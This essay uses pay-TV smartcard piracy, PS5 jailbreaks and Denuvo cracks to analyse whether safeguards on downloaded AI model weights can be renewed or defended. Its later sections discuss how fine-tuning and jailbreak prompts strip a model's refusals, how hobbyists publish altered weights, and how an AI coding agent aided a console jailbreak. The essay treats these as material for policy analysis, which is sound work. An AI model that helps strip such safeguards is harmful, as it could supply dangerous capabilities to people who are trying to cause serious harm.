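Satellite television companies, like the film studios with DVDs, depended on equipment already in millions of homes, and pirates repeatedly broke their protection in the 1990s. Unlike the studios, the television companies kept recovering, because they had built their systems so that they could change part of the protection after customers had it. Where a system has this ability, called renewability, the premise that a maker cannot change copies people already hold is false, or at least incomplete.

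### Scrambled pictures and a replaceable card

A satellite sends the same signal to everyone beneath it, so a pay-TV operator has to control who can watch it after it arrives. An operator with the right to show a film only in Poland, for example, must keep out viewers in Germany who can receive the same broadcast. The first systems, from the 1970s, distorted the picture in simple ways, such as occasionally inverting it, and anyone with an oscilloscope and some patience could undo the distortion.

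*Copyright and DRM* describes the systems that replaced them in the late 1980s, which divided the work into three parts:

1. The operator scrambles the picture and mixes control messages into the broadcast. In a system called Videocrypt, it cut each line of the picture at a secret point and swapped the two halves.
2. A set-top box in the customer's home puts the picture back together, but it needs a new key about every half-second to do so.
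3. A smartcard, a plastic card with a small processor in it, sits in the box and turns the control messages into those keys.

The card computed each key from a series of recent messages:

key = MAC(K; m₁, m₂, m₃, m₄)

Here m₁ to m₄ are the messages, K is a master key stored in the card, and MAC is a calculation whose result nobody can predict without K. Some messages also carried commands for a particular card, such as one to stop working because its owner had not paid.

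The unscrambling chip was expensive, so operators wanted the box to last for years. The card cost only a few dollars. Operators kept the secrets in the card so that they could recover from a break by mailing customers new cards, without replacing the boxes.

### Pirate cards in the 1990s

The early attacks came from hobbyists. Every box needed the same keys for a given programme, so one subscriber could record them and post them online for people who had taped the scrambled broadcast. This did little damage because few viewers wanted to buy or build the necessary adapter. Other hobbyists used "blockers", which filtered out messages addressed to their own card, so they could cancel a subscription and keep watching. Somebody bought a second-hand computer and recovered one operator's entire subscriber management system from the hard disk, including its master keys. Enthusiasts then wrote software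 that imitated a card but ignored commands to switch off.

Commercial pirates did more harm by examining the chips inside genuine cards, extracting the secrets and selling clones, usually within months of a new card's release. Ireland became a haven for them after the industry lost a lawsuit there. By mid-1995, Sky, the UK's main satellite broadcaster, was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards, most of which came by mail order from Dublin. Operators were reluctant to replace every card more than once a year, since most subscribers paid less than $20 a month.

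Pay television operators needed a way to disable cloned cards while leaving the genuine ones working. They bought pirate cards and looked for any way they behaved differently from genuine ones. One of their most effective tricks was to broadcast a control message containing a short program, which each card ran as part of its key calculation. The operator chose a program that gave different answers on genuine and cloned cards, and an accidental difference in timing between the two was enough to make this possible. The clone therefore produced the wrong key, and its owner saw only a scrambled picture.

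Competition among pirates helped operators find such differences. Anderson points out that a pirate who sold a 99% correct forgery after three weeks would drive out one who took three months to make a 99.9% correct one. Operators also learned to wait before switching off a clone. The delay gave a pirate time to win many customers and put his rivals out of business, and he would then lose his reputation when all his cards failed together. If the operator waited too long, however, the pirate might become rich enough to be a lasting problem.

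### Cancelling one card among ten million

If pirates copy the key from one subscriber's card, the operator wants to cancel that card and leave the others working. This is called revocation. The operator could send a new master key separately to every other subscriber, but the broadcast had room for only about ten control messages a second, so reaching ten million subscribers would take more than eleven days.

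The Eurocrypt system had a faster method, which arranged the cards in a tree. Each card had its own key at the bottom. Neighbouring cards shared a group key, neighbouring groups shared another, and so on up to the master key, which every card held. A card held only the keys on the path from its own position to the top.

Suppose there are eight cards. The master key M covers all of them, A covers cards 1 to 4, and B covers cards 5 to 8. Within A's group, C covers cards 1 and 2, and D covers cards 3 and 4. Someone who has copied card 3 knows M, A and D, so the operator has to replace all three. Five messages are enough:

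| Message | Cards that can read it |
|---|---|
| New D, encrypted with card 4's own key | 4 |
| New A, encrypted with the new D | 4 |
| New A, encrypted with C | 1 and 2 |
| New M, encrypted with the new A | 1, 2 and 4 |
| New M, encrypted with B | 5 to 8 |

Every card except card 3 now has the new master key. In general, the operator sends two messages for each level of the tree, except at the lowest level, where it needs only one. For a tree with d levels, the total is

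2d − 1.

Each extra level doubles the number of cards the tree can hold. Ten million cards need 24 levels, because 2²³ is about 8.4 million and 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million. The operator can therefore cancel one card with

2 × 24 − 1 = 47 messages,

which take less than five seconds to broadcast once.

Revocation works only if the operator knows which card the pirates copied. Pirates could make the copied cards harder to identify by putting keys from several subscribers in each clone, and operators wanted ways to identify leaked keys without taking every pirate card apart.

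### How the operators got ahead

Operators eventually made cards that were much harder to copy. They built secret encryption algorithms into the circuits of the card's processor, so a pirate could no longer read the algorithm out with a probe and had to trace thousands of logic gates instead. Only a handful of laboratories could do that, and the industry gave many of them consultancy work or other sponsorship. Operators also put unused features in their cards, which they could switch on after the next break. Meanwhile, they took the main commercial pirates to court, and one pirate, Chris Cary, went to prison.

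They were also lucky with the scrambling itself, which a new card could not repair. In 1995 the researcher Markus Kuhn reconstructed Videocrypt pictures without any key by working out how the pieces of each line fitted together. Doing this in real time took a university supercomputer. By 2000 an ordinary PC could do it, but the major operators in richer countries were about to move to digital encryption. If cheap computers had been that fast a few years earlier, replacing the cards would not have stopped piracy.

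Pay television in the United States kept growing until 2008, when three-quarters of households had it. It then lost customers to Netflix and other streaming services. Its operators never stopped piracy completely, but they kept it small enough for the business to survive.

### The PlayStation 5 in 2026

Sony and hackers had a similar contest over the PlayStation 5 in autumn 2026. On 29 September, hackers released Relapse, a jailbreak (a way to take control of a device and remove its maker's restrictions). Harper (2026) reported in *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here* that it worked on every version of the console's firmware (system software) from 7.00 to 13.60.

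Firmware version 13.60 was released only in July. Hawking explains in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation* (2026) that hackers had usually needed months to find a new flaw after each update, which limited jailbreaks to consoles with old firmware. He wonders whether AI coding assistants have shortened that time, but notes that only the hackers could confirm it.

Sony released version 14.10 in early October, and the known jailbreaks stopped working on consoles that installed it. Less than three weeks later, on 20 October, a developer called Gezine posted a twelve-second video of a console running 14.10 with a menu that Sony reserves for developers. Gezine kept the method private. *PS5 Firmware 14.10 zeigt Debug Settings, was heißt das für GTA 6?* (SecurityDog, 2026) reports that Gezine also said the usual way of copying games off the console no longer seemed to work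 on version 14, and suspected that copying them would now require a separate flaw in the hypervisor. The video was evidence of a partial break, still far from a tool for playing pirated games.

The next day Sony released version 14.20. Harper (2026) reported in *Sony Patches PS5 Again* that a hacker had run unapproved code on it within hours, though without reaching the core of the operating system. Sony issued two more versions in November. The second, 14.23, came out the day before the widely awaited *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and Sony told players they needed the update to play the game.

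A decrypted copy of GTA 6 appeared online on 25 November, six days after the game's release. Chundawat (2026), in *GTA 6 Game Dump Surfaces on PS5 Jailbreak, Raising Piracy Concerns*, gives its size as 540 gigabytes and says it reportedly ran on a jailbroken PlayStation 5. PlayGround.ru's *В сеть утекла расшифрованная PS5-версия GTA 6* also describes it as a working copy for hacked consoles. A hacker who makes PlayStation videos had warned people not to count on a pirated copy, and Parreno (2026), in *Hacker Confirms GTA 6 Won't Be Dumped On PS5's Latest Firmware*, took this as confirmation that there wouldn't be one.

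On 3 December Sony released version 14.40 of the PS5 firmware, its fourth update in six weeks according to VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026). A hacker known as Jordy, whom Sony had paid $50,000 for reporting an earlier flaw, had already announced a finished jailbreak for version 14.23. *New PS5 system update arrives days after hacker teases new jailbreak* (Lewis, 2026) quotes Jordy as promising to publish the jailbreak if Sony had not fixed the flaw by 1 January. Much of this account rests on the hackers' own posts, and some of the methods they announced may never become usable tools.

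### What an update can and cannot do

An update closes a known hole on every console that installs it. An owner who wants to keep a jailbreak can refuse the update, so Sony has to discourage refusal. GamesRadar+'s *Another PS5 jailbreak has seemingly arrived ahead of GTA 6* notes that console makers typically require the latest firmware for new games. By mid-October, owners were reporting that a console without firmware 14.10 could no longer sign in to PlayStation Network, Sony's online service, although Sony had not confirmed this. According to SecurityDog's *Jailbreak-PS5 verliert offenbar den PSN-Zugang, was geht noch?* (2026), such an owner would lose the online shop, much of multiplayer gaming, and possibly some downloaded games that start only after checking a licence. Sony can also permanently ban an account or a console from its services.

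These measures don't reach a jailbroken console if its owner keeps it offline, and people who trade in jailbreaks advise each other to stay on the oldest firmware they can. An update also can't recall a game that someone has already decrypted. The published jailbreaks reportedly worked only on older firmware, so the pirated *Grand Theft Auto VI* was probably running on consoles that had never installed the version Sony required. Updates can't stop people from distributing pirated games either. An app called Overdrive, which imitated Sony's shop and offered full games for free, disappeared within a day of its release, but clones soon replaced it.

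Even a console that installs every update has some secrets that updates can't change. Harper reported that earlier in 2026 hackers had uncovered the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys, which Sony can't change in consoles it has already sold.

### Why developers cannot recall released weights

Both recoveries depended on a live connection to the customer, a reason for the customer to keep it, and new material worth protecting. Downloaded weights come with none of these by default:

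| Requirement | Pay television | PlayStation 5 | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live connection | The broadcast itself | Internet, which the owner can switch off | Not needed to run the model |
| Reason to stay connected | Nothing to watch without it | Online play, the shop and new games | None for someone with a working copy |
| New material to protect | New programmes every day | New games | Later models, which leave the old one intact |

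Pay television operators were in the strongest position to replace broken protection, because the signal that carried the programmes also carried the control messages. A customer could block some of the messages but could not keep watching after disconnecting from the operator. A PlayStation owner can disconnect and keep playing old games. The holder of a model's weights loses nothing by disconnecting, because the model can still answer new questions.

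A console update overwrites the old firmware, and console makers can block users from going back to it. A model developer can also publish a corrected version, and many users will download it, but the new weights are a separate file, so someone who prefers the old ones can keep them.

Software companies have renewed protection on ordinary computers when customers continued to need something from them. Windows Media Player handled the keys for protected music and films in a component that people occasionally reverse-engineered, and Microsoft replaced that component through Windows updates. A model developer could create the same dependence by keeping an essential part of the model on a server, but then the model would no longer be open-weight.

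Without a connection to the published weights, a developer also can't change their defences in response to an attack. Sky's engineers could buy a clone, study it for as long as they liked and then send a message that disabled it. A developer who publishes weights has to choose every defence in advance, and attackers can study the result for years. Keeping a feature in reserve doesn't help, because the developer can't switch it on later, and attackers can test and train against any defence in the weights from the first day.

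### Protecting the next model

A developer might reply that a series of models is renewable even if each model isn't, because the developer can study how people removed one model's safeguards and train the next model differently. As better models appear, fewer people will want the old one, so its broken safeguards will matter less. Pay television worked partly in this way, since a viewer whose cloned card failed on Saturday missed that evening's match, and a tape of last week's match was a poor substitute.

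For a company selling models, this is a good answer, since customers compare its latest model with what competitors offer. The danger from a model doesn't depend on such a comparison. Let c be the amount of useful help that a model can give with a harmful task, and T the amount that a particular person needs in order to succeed. The model is dangerous in that person's hands if

c ≥ T.

A better model has a higher c, but releasing it doesn't lower the c of the model that people already have. A model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon last year can still do so after three better models have come out.

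The old model becomes less dangerous only if T rises, that is, if the task itself gets harder. That can happen in computer security, where defenders can use newer models to find and repair the flaws that an older one would have found. The older model then becomes less useful against systems that people keep up to date. In biology, defenders may have to develop vaccines, stockpile treatments and tighten controls on materials, which takes much longer.

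An old model's c can also rise after its release, because people can fine-tune the model on newly published material or connect it to better software tools. Cheaper computers let more people run the model, though they don't make it more capable. A model that seemed safe to publish because few people had suitable hardware may have many more potential misusers five years later.

Improving the next model's safeguards therefore helps most while every published model is still below the danger threshold, because a broken safeguard then does little harm and the developer learns from it. With the first model above the threshold, a mistake could be dangerous, and the developer cannot correct it in the copies people have downloaded. A developer who isn't sure where the threshold lies could run a new model on its own servers first, where it can replace a safeguard that fails, and decide later whether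 to publish the weights. Waiting gives defenders time to prepare, but the developer can't withdraw the weights after publication if defenders are not ready.

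## What decides whether anyone attacks: reward, effort and law

Sky's pirates wanted to sell cards, and many of the people who attacked the PlayStation 3 wanted to run Linux on it. The premise that someone will make the effort depends on what such people expect to gain and lose. In simplified form, a person has reason to attack a protection if

pR > C + qL.

R is what success is worth to the attacker, p is their chance of succeeding, C is the effort and money the attempt takes, q is their chance of getting caught, and L is the penalty. Few attackers do this calculation, but it separates the things a defender can change. Stronger protection lowers p and raises C, a good official product lowers R, and a lawsuit raises q for everyone who hears about it.

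C can even be negative, as it was for the hobbyists described in *Copyright and DRM* who removed protection "for sport". Someone who enjoys the work will do it for no other reward, and a harder lock may be more fun to break. Because one successful attacker can supply everyone else, the defender has to worry about the most motivated attacker, even if most customers have no interest in breaking the protection.

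### Subsidised consoles

Console makers create much of the reward themselves. Buyers care more about the price of a console than about what they will spend on it in the end, Anderson explains, so it makes sense to sell the console cheaply and recover the money from games. In 2002 Huang estimated that Microsoft lost $100 to $200 on each Xbox. It earned about $7 on a game from another publisher and three to four times as much on one of its own. If an owner bought one Microsoft game for every two from other publishers, the average profit per game was

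($7 + $7 + $21 to $28) / 3 ≈ $12 to $14.

At that rate, Microsoft would need to sell 14 to 17 games to recover a $200 loss. Huang estimated slightly more, about 20 games, or more than $1,000 of software.

An owner who copied those games could therefore save a lot of money. Microsoft's subsidy also attracted people who didn't want games, because the Xbox had a 733 MHz processor and a 10-gigabyte hard disk, much like an ordinary PC. Anyone who bought one to run Linux cost Microsoft $100 to $200 without pirating anything. Huang listed this use among the things Microsoft had to prevent, along with copying, cheating in online games and running Xbox games on a PC.

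Huang thought Microsoft needed only enough of a deterrent, not an unbreakable lock, to get owners to buy about $1,000 worth of games, or $200 worth of online services, over a console's life. If Microsoft lost $200 on each console and 5% of owners defeated the lock and never bought a game, the loss from those owners would average $10 per console sold. Microsoft could recover that if each of the other owners bought one more game. But if someone used a tampered AI model to make a biological weapon, no number of well-behaved users could offset the harm.

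### Giving people less reason to attack

A company can also weaken the motive to attack without changing the protection itself. Hackers broke the PlayStation 3's protection about 12 months after Sony stopped supporting Linux on it. The hackers who pointed this out had wanted Linux themselves, so they had an interest in blaming Sony's decision, but the timing is consistent with their explanation.

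The Xbox One may be another example. Its official developer mode let people run home-made software without breaking its security. Many of its games also came out on PC, where pirates could copy them without touching the console, and pirates had little left to gain by the time someone did break it. The developer mode and the PC releases would have left fewer people with a reason to spend months attacking the console, though its careful design must account for much of the twelve years it went unbroken.

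A developer of open-weight models could use the same approach. A model that refuses questions about medicine, sex or computer security annoys many people who mean no harm, and some of them will retrain it and share the result. If it refused only requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, most users would never encounter the safeguard and have no reason to remove it.

### Unbroken locks and missing attacks

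A lock that nobody has broken may be strong, or it may protect something that few people want. Suppose half of all locks are strong and half are weak, and a determined attack breaks 10% of the strong ones and 90% of the weak ones. If every lock faces such an attack, the chance that an unbroken lock is strong is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%.

If only one lock in ten faces a determined attack, 99% of the strong locks and 91% of the weak ones survive. The chance that an unbroken lock is strong is then

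0.99 / (0.99 + 0.91) ≈ 52%,

which is hardly better than the 50% we started with. Long survival is good evidence of strength only if capable people had a reason to attack.

Publicity distorts the record in the opposite direction, because copy protection usually makes the news only when it is broken. If determined attackers take on 20 of 100 protected products and break 18, someone who follows the news will hear about 18 failures and may conclude that protection never works, although 82 products are still intact. But a developer who expects determined attacks should pay more attention to the 18 out of 20, because the 80 products that nobody attacked provide little evidence of what would happen to a model that somebody badly wants to alter.

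That second figure is hard to find in practice. People who spend months on a console and give up seldom announce it, so nobody knows how many serious attacks have failed. The WhibOx contests are a rare exception, because the organisers published every entry, and attackers eventually broke all 265 of them. However, the contests tested only one kind of protection, which hides keys in running code.

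The same uncertainty will apply to any future safeguard that stays unbroken for a year after a model's release. A developer can reduce it by paying skilled people to attack the model before release and recording their failures as well as their successes.

### AI and the cost of reverse engineering

Reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program operates, has always taken skill and patience. Much of the protection in ordinary software makes this work longer and more tedious. AI can reduce the effort because tedium doesn't slow it down and because software can automatically check the results of some kinds of reverse engineering.

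Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games do work of this kind. They write code they think is equivalent, compile it into machine code and compare the result with the original game, repeating the process until the two match. Volunteer teams used to spend years on a single game. An AI agent can repeat the same cycle without supervision because the comparison shows whether each attempt worked, as TechSpot noted in *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026).

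In October 2026, decomp.dev, a site for hobbyists who rebuild games' source code, announced that it was closing. 404 Media (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported that the site blamed AI for breaking the community side of the work. Hawking also connects AI with a sudden abundance of unauthorised ports of games to machines they were never sold on. Rebuilding a game's source code differs from breaking its copy protection but requires some of the same skills.

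AI has also helped with at least one documented console jailbreak. In October 2026 Sammy Hajhamid, known online as pepsipu, released the first software-only jailbreak for Nintendo's Switch 2. Harper (2026) reports in *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip* that Hajhamid had help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The jailbreak lets owners back up saved games, run home-made software and alter games, but it disappears when the console is turned off. Hajhamid also had Codex insert characters from elsewhere into *Mario Kart World*.

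"Help" could mean anything from finding the flaw to writing routine code, so the case doesn't show that AI can replace a skilled hacker. The jailbreak also wasn't especially quick. It came about 16 months after the console went on sale in June 2025, while researchers disclosed the fatal flaw in the original Switch 13 months after its release. Nintendo had probably built stronger protection the second time, so we can't tell from these dates how much time Codex saved.

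The only sign that AI was used in the PlayStation 5 jailbreaks of the same autumn is how quickly they appeared. A run of newly discovered flaws, or several hackers releasing work they had been saving, could also explain that speed.

Removing a model's refusals already takes little effort, because software can do it automatically. A future safeguard that relied on attacks needing weeks of tedious expert work would be vulnerable to AI that can do that work, as obfuscated programs are. An attacker can easily automate checking whether a model still refuses a question, but checking whether its answer about a pathogen is correct is much harder, so the attacker may not know how much dangerous ability the altered model has.

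### Section 1201 and its exemptions

The law can deter people from attacks that technology fails to prevent. Ordinary copyright law penalises copying a film without permission. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act also forbids breaking the digital lock on it, even for someone who bought the film and copies nothing. Other provisions in the section forbid making or distributing tools for breaking such locks, and the film studios sued the magazine *2600* under one of these provisions over DeCSS.

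Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the US Copyright Office, can exempt particular uses from the ban on breaking access controls. Hawking notes that owners may jailbreak a smartphone, smart TV or router, but not a games console. They may, however, bypass a console's lock to repair or replace its disc drive, provided they restore the protection afterwards.

Huang thought in 2002 that a legal or economic barrier could be enough of a deterrent for a console maker. He also called the Act "a significant psychological threat" to many researchers in the United States. If that threat stops people from looking for flaws or publishing them, companies will learn less about their own mistakes. A commercial pirate who expects to make a fortune may be harder to discourage.

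### Lawsuits against people who break locks

Companies and prosecutors can take legal action only against people they can find, under laws that apply where those people live. Norway had no equivalent of section 1201 when prosecutors charged Jon Lech Johansen over DeCSS, so they relied on an older law against breaking into other people's data. The courts acquitted him in 2003 because he had bought the films he was opening.

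Sky had more success with Chris Cary, but it took persistence. Cary sold pirate smartcards through a company in Ireland, beyond the reach of British law. According to Anderson, Sky's investigators gathered evidence that he was running the business from Britain, and Sky prosecuted him privately after the authorities declined to. He later escaped from prison, and Sky's detectives found him in New Zealand. Sky could justify the expense because Cary was a major supplier, so stopping him cut off many customers at once.

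Anderson points out that suing an ordinary user in a small claims court over a few dollars' worth of software costs more than it recovers. From 1988, Microsoft and other companies instead concentrated on large businesses, working through trade bodies that brought well-publicised cases and sent threatening letters to smaller firms.

A lawsuit from September 2026 shows that anonymous attackers are still difficult to reach. Denuvo, whose software protects many PC games, sued someone known only as "voices38" in a federal court in California. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) lists *Resident Evil Requiem*, *Black Myth: Wukong* and *Hogwarts Legacy* among the 26 games in the suit. Denuvo asked for damages under section 1201 and an order forbidding voices38 to crack any current or future game that Denuvo protects.

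Denuvo's complaint identified a Discord account, a Reddit account and seven accounts on the games shop Steam. Records from those companies could help Denuvo discover who voices38 is, if the court lets it demand them. By the time VGC reported the case, voices38 had cracked more games and written on Reddit that "everything will continue as normal".

The lawsuit may have had more effect on people it did not name than on the defendant, who carried on. Two weeks after Denuvo filed it, TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that the group, DenuvOwO, had shut down after a member expressed concern about legal action, apparently for fear of being sued. The lawsuit could not remove the cracks and bypasses that people had already downloaded.

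Legal pressure works best when only a few people have the necessary skill. Hawking compares console makers to the music industry, which could sue Napster but gained little from suing individual families who shared songs. If AI eventually lets almost anyone jailbreak a console, lawsuits will do little for Sony because there will be too many people to sue.

### Why section 1201 probably does not protect refusals

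In 2024 the Copyright Office considered whether researchers who test AI systems for bias and dangerous behaviour needed an exemption. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, supported an exemption modelled on the existing one for security research. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against it.

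The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives the Register of Copyrights' reasons. A person breaks section 1201 only if they "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" a technical measure without the copyright owner's permission, and only if that measure effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Under the law, a measure does this if, in normal operation, it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment" to gain access.

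CSS was weak but meets this definition, because a player needs a key to open a film. Perlmutter found that a chatbot's guardrails, including filters, hidden instructions and the training that teaches a model to refuse, don't work this way. A user needs no key or permission to get an answer, and an almost unlimited range of ordinary prompts will produce one. Jailbreak prompts may defeat a guardrail's purpose, but in her view the system processes them like any other prompt.

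She also discussed fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals. She concluded that refusal training was "unlikely to be an effective control", partly because research showed that people can damage it by accident while training a model for a harmless purpose. Because refusals are this fragile, they are a poor technical defence and are also hard to protect under section 1201.

Her decision concerned services that companies run on their own servers. The researchers had given no example of section 1201 obstructing work on open-weight models, and one of their sources said researchers preferred such models because no company could close their accounts for testing them. The decision is an agency's view of the evidence it received and does not bind a court, but its reasoning about refusal training doesn't depend on where the model runs.

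In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Peter Henderson of Princeton University and Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School reach the same conclusion about open weights more directly. The developer has given everyone access, so nobody has to get past an access control. They consider whether a developer could argue instead that the model has memorised copyrighted books and that its refusals stop people from extracting them. But the developer would then have to admit in court that its model contains other people's books, which AI companies facing copyright lawsuits have good reason to avoid.

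Keeping encrypted weights in a protected chip would fit section 1201's definition better, because nobody could use them without a key. Even then, the section would apply only if the encryption protected a copyrighted work. Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights are largely not copyrightable, and the Copyright Office treated the question as unsettled.

The next review is under way. According to the *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office received 43 petitions to renew exemptions and intends to recommend renewing all but one, which covers the repair of medical devices. It will consider that one alongside proposals for new or wider exemptions. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026, and any exemptions it grants will last from October 2027 to October 2030.

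*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) mentions proposals on captioning, smart TVs, video games and repair, but none on AI safety research. The exemptions the US Copyright Office intends to renew include one for security research and two that let academics at non-profit institutions analyse large collections of texts or films. In its October notice, the office confirmed that these academics may break digital locks to assemble training data for AI models. US law is therefore clearer about breaking a lock to train a model than about removing a model's safeguards.

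### Licences and AI laws

A developer can also use a model's licence to forbid people from removing its safeguards. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2, for example, bans intentionally removing the model's safety measures. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to modify the model.

Even where a licence forbids removal, the developer may struggle to enforce it. An ordinary open-source licence depends on copyright. It permits people to copy a program on certain conditions, and they lose that permission if they break the conditions. If weights are not copyrightable, people don't need permission to copy them, so the developer has no permission to withdraw.

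The developer could still try to sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose Alice accepts a licence, removes a model's refusals and posts the result under different terms, and Bob downloads it. The developer may have a claim against Alice, if it can find her, but probably not against Bob. Henderson and Lemley add that US copyright law may override some contract claims. They think judges are more likely to enforce terms against harmful uses than terms against competition, because preventing harmful uses is in the public interest.

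When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no company had sued for money or an injunction over these terms, and companies had at most suspended users' accounts. Many developers also collected their training data from websites whose terms forbid it. If they asked a court to enforce their own terms strictly, they could strengthen the cases against them over that data.

Few AI laws deal with removing safeguards from downloaded weights. California's AI Transparency Act comes close by requiring large developers to make their licensees keep a model's ability to mark its output as AI-generated, and to withdraw the licence from anyone who removes it. But the requirement doesn't cover other safeguards, such as refusals to help with weapons. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models can treat someone who modifies a model as its new developer, with legal duties of their own. The modification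 must take more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and fine-tuning away refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

Using an altered model to make a biological weapon is already a serious crime almost everywhere, so a separate penalty for removing the safeguard would do little to deter someone who plans to make one. It might do more to deter a hobbyist who publishes altered models under a recognisable name and has no plans to hurt anyone.

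### Pirates and people who want to do serious harm

Most people who remove protections want something fairly harmless, such as free games, a cheap computer or a model that doesn't lecture them. There are many of them, and they can discuss the work openly, share partial results and earn a reputation from it. Someone who wants to kill large numbers of people has few allies and can't safely ask strangers for help. These people are probably less skilled on average than the best hobbyists because there are so few of them.

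If a safeguard blocked only what these people wanted, it would face a much weaker group of attackers than a popular game does. But these people can also use what hobbyists publish for other reasons. Someone who retrains a model to write violent fiction may also weaken its refusals about weapons, and then publish the altered weights.

Let h be the chance that hobbyists publish a version of a model without its safeguards, and d the chance that a particular dangerous person could produce one alone. If the two are independent, the chance that this person gets one is

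1 − (1 − h)(1 − d).

Suppose a dangerous person has only a 1% chance of altering the model alone. If there is a 90% chance that hobbyists publish a suitable version, the person has about a 90% chance of getting an altered model. If the chance that hobbyists publish one falls to 5%, the person's chance drops to about 6%. The developer gains far more here by keeping hobbyists from publishing a suitable version than by making the dangerous person's own attempt harder.

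This strengthens the case for safeguards that harmless users never notice, but a safeguard must also remain intact when someone removes the model's other refusals. If one round of fine-tuning removes every safeguard, hobbyists will remove the protection against weapons without caring about it or perhaps even knowing it was there. If the safeguard does survive, the developer will still have little evidence of its strength, because the most skilled people will have had the least reason to attack it.

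Lawsuits are also less useful against dangerous people than against pirates. Voices38 has to publish cracks for anyone else to benefit from them, and each release gives Denuvo something to investigate. But if someone secretly alters a model, the developer won't know whom to sue.

A government weapons programme can hire experts, buy computing power and keep the results secret, so it could probably defeat a safeguard that held against every hobbyist. But it would also have its own scientists, so it might need the model's help much less than a small group would.

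## Protection that only has to last weeks: Denuvo and PC games

A big PC game earns most of its money in the first weeks after release, so its publisher can benefit from copy protection even if it is eventually cracked. The Austrian company Denuvo sells its protection software on that basis. "What we do is protect the initial sales," its sales director, Elmar Fischer, said in GamesIndustry.biz's *Denuvo*, a 2018 interview. A run of embarrassingly quick cracks had by then given Denuvo a reason to claim a modest goal, but it had described the same goal when its protection still looked close to unbeatable. Parkin (2016), in *Can 'hard to crack' Denuvo win the cat-and-mouse game of PC piracy?*, quotes another director, Thomas Goebl, as saying that the company wanted to delay the first crack while people were deciding whether to buy a game or pirate it.

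By this standard, what matters is the protection window, the time between a game's release and the first working crack or bypass.

### A licence ticket and hundreds of checks

Before Denuvo, most PC games relied on a licence check supplied by the online shop that sold them. Goebl told Parkin that pirates used automatic tools to remove these checks on the day of release. The publisher Electronic Arts asked for something stronger and became Denuvo's first backer.

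When a buyer first starts a game with Denuvo, the software sends details of the computer's hardware to a server. The server returns a licence ticket that matches only that hardware, so the ticket isn't valid if someone copies it to another machine along with the game. This part of the scheme is a machine fingerprint, much like the one Anderson worked on in 1989. If the game checked the ticket only once, a cracker could remove that check as easily as any other licence check.

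Denuvo instead weaves many checks into the game's own code. It also translates parts of the game into instructions for an imaginary processor, which an included program called a virtual machine carries out. A cracker has to work out how the imaginary processor operates before reading those parts. Antipov, in *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать* (Why Denuvo is so hard to crack), argues that a cracker who has understood one mechanism still faces hundreds of further checks and false branches, so no single secret technology explains the difficulty. Goebl said that other products were easier to remove because a cracker could see where the game's code jumped to the security code.

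The number of checks matters because missing one can be enough to stop the game. Suppose a game has 300 checks and a cracker has a 99% chance of finding and disabling each one, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all at the first attempt is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The cracker can play the game until it fails, repair that spot and try again. The checks therefore delay a crack without making it unlikely in the end, and the publisher is paying only for that delay.

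Denuvo can inconvenience paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* lists limited activations, repeated contact with Denuvo's servers, and stuttering in some games, although Denuvo denies that its software slows games down. In November 2021, several games stopped working for their owners, reportedly because Denuvo had let a domain name expire.

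### From 48 days to less than none

The first game with Denuvo, *FIFA 15*, went uncracked for 48 days in 2014, when crackers often needed only a few days to break a game's protection. By January 2016 the Chinese group 3DM had spent more than a month trying to crack *Just Cause 3*, and its founder, known as Bird Sister, feared that in two years there would be "no free games to play in the world". The game was still uncracked in April.

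Crackers recovered that summer. According to MCV's *Denuvo on fighting the war against piracy*, an illegitimate copy of *Rise of the Tomb Raider* appeared 193 days after the game's launch, and *Inside* was cracked within six weeks. In PCGamesInsider.biz's *Denuvo*, the company's chief executive, Reinhard Blaukovitsch, said in 2017 that more than 40% of the games released with Denuvo since the previous November remained uncracked, and that the others had lasted more than 50 days on average. These are the company's own numbers, and they cover only about half a year. By October 2017, crackers were breaking the protection on several major games on the day of release.

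| Game | Released | Protection window | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FIFA 15* | 2014 | 48 days | Crack |
| *Rise of the Tomb Raider* | 2016 | 193 days | Crack |
| *Inside* | 2016 | 6 weeks | Crack |
| *Rime* | 2017 | 5 days | Crack |
| *Assassin's Creed Origins* | 2017 | About 3 months | Crack |
| *Hitman 2* | 2018 | None (3 days before official release) | Crack |
| *Resident Evil Requiem* | 2026 | About an hour | Bypass |
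| *Pragmata* | 2026 | None (2 days before official release) | Bypass |
| *Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* | 2026 | Less than a day | Crack |

Each time Denuvo changed its protection, its games stayed uncracked for longer, until crackers caught up. A new layer of obfuscation in 2018 made them work for weeks or months on each game, but by 2019 they were again cracking many games within a week. After further changes, Denuvo had its best years from 2020 to 2025, when most of its games remained uncracked. Tom's Hardware reports that apparently only two people were actively cracking it in those years, first someone called Empress and then voices38.

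Like other protections that few people attack, Denuvo may have been weaker in those years than its record suggests. The long delays before games were cracked depended on how two people spent their time, and a new group with a new idea could end them quickly.

### The bypasses of 2026

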